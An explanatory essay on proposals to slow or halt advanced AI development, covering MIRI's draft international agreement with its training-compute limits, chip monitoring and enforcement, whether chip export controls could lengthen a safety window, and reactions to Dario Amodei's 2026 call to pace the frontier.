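A reader thought MIRI had given up on alignment research too early. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried an original approach, many of them starting from similar assumptions, and argued that science sometimes moves suddenly, as it did with Einstein and Darwin. The reader thought somebody might solve alignment within ten years, in which case a ten-year halt would be enough. But ten years is longer than any window Yudkowsky had forecast, so the project would still need more time than its lead provided.

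### What the agreement would require

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes postponing artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking) for "potentially decades". They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could more easily end a long halt early than extend a short one that proved inadequate.

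They suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over many years and broad agreement that its methods work. Another is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution, which resembles the project Yudkowsky called unrealistic eight years earlier.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other's compliance. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It would also require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The last column of the table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach each limit if it ran at full speed, which real clusters rarely do.

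| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | About 10 weeks |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | About 2 years |

These limits are strict. Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from early 2025, took about four times the prohibited amount. A secret cluster just below the size limit could break the rule on existing models within a few months, but it would need about two years to train a forbidden model from scratch. Adding chips would shorten that time but make the cluster easier to detect.

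Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few companies that make them. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers would have to give their code and data to an international technical body before any run above the lowest limit. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the body could pause it if it found something alarming. Either country could also request inspections at short notice, and both would keep using their own intelligence services.

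The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year if research continues, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to the power of one home computer in about three and a half to four and a half years. A month later, the same team's median estimate was sixteenfold a year, which would shorten that to less than two years.

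A single invention can also save years of work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to make the restrictions easier by banning only work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do such work. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

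### Whether governments could enforce it

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates almost match Yudkowsky's three months or two years, and the team draws the same conclusion from them about a handful of cooperating projects. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2021, the team thinks the leading governments could stop the rest.

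In another post, MIRI's governance team argued that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects in countries that refused to join. The agreement would let its members use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes aimed narrowly at facilities developing superintelligence. So MIRI still accepts the point about force that Yudkowsky made in 2021, but it expects that economic pressure would usually be enough. It wants states to set rules for the use of force before they need to use it.

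The two positions also concern different moments. Yudkowsky was discussing what governments could do once an AGI existed, when a thief could copy it and run it. The agreement would stop development before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody had already trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control the running of AI models as well as their training, which would be much more intrusive. The agreement would delay the start of the window, but it might do little to lengthen the window once it had begun.

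Nuclear agreements are an imperfect precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got them. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book carries another version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It says that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, so even one such failure would be too many.

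In the book's draft, a fifteen-member council decides most matters by majority, with seats reserved for the five permanent members of the Security Council. In the team's draft, the United States and China would at first be the only council members, and their decisions would have to be unanimous. That would make it easier to start an agreement, but either country could block a decision.

A member country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, or could break the rules. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they acknowledge that a country might then build a superintelligence too quickly for others to intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place because they thought governments were more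 likely to accept this, and they expected good inspections to make up for the shorter warning.

They also concede that there is no political will for the agreement yet. They suggest that the United States and China begin with information sharing and limited commitments, then move to the full halt as concern grows. In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to MIRI's views, its research leadership put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90 per cent. Somebody who accepts that number can rationally support a plan that will probably fail. At a risk of 5 per cent, there is more reason to worry about the plan's downsides, which include lost benefits from AI and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

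### Whether chip controls could have helped all along

If governments can control chips in 2025, perhaps they could have used such controls to lengthen the window Yudkowsky forecast in 2021. A reader made this objection to MIRI's writers in 2022. Chip factories are extremely expensive, and the reader noted that the most advanced ones depend on one company's machines and are in countries protected by the US or China. If both governments believed careless projects had a 10 per cent chance of ending the world, they could refuse to sell chips to anybody who rejected safeguards. Facebook, Yudkowsky's usual example of a careless follower, would stop if the US government told it to. The reader guessed that such controls would last for a decade but not two.

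How much the controls would have lengthened the window depends on how fast the computing power needed for AGI falls. Suppose the first AGI takes a thousand times as much computing power as the controls leave to any other group. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, the others have to wait about 6.3 years, more than three times Yudkowsky's longest window of two years. If it falls sixteenfold, they wait 2.5 years. If it falls sixtyfold, the higher of the MIRI team's two averages, they wait only 1.7 years, so the controls would not have lengthened his longest window.

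The controls could also delay the first AGI. Epoch has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. If better methods add a further threefold gain each year, an AGI that would otherwise arrive in five years would take about twelve if governments froze the size of training runs and research continued. The freeze would only postpone the problem unless governments also restricted research or people used the time to solve alignment.

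Chip controls are weakest against theft, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. The annotated treaty also warns that enforcement could become much harder if researchers found a way to build AI with fewer specialized chips. Yudkowsky therefore had some reason not to count on chip controls in 2021, though he didn't give it in the chat. The reader was right that the technology didn't fix the window at two years.

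### Amodei's extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive made a smaller request in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had become convinced partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He feared that powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

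Amodei believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. Yudkowsky asked for a lead of about that length in 2017, but Amodei wanted all the leading companies to create the time together. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with others, including China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis.

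He didn't want the slowdown to let China overtake the United States, so he also supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and imitation of American models. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a rival is L months behind and keeps working at full speed, while the leader slows to a fraction s of its usual speed. The rival catches up after t months, where

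t = L + s × t

By then the leader has given up t − s × t months of progress, which equals L. The leader can't gain more time than its original lead before the rival draws level, however gently it slows down. Epoch found that American models were seven months ahead of Chinese models on average, so American companies could gain seven months, not a year or two. They would gain more if Chinese companies were learning from American models, since a slowdown would then hold back both.

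Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea of a slowdown in September. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thought Amodei was asking for too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the safety research. The American lead over China was far shorter than that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly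 to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he wanted American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.
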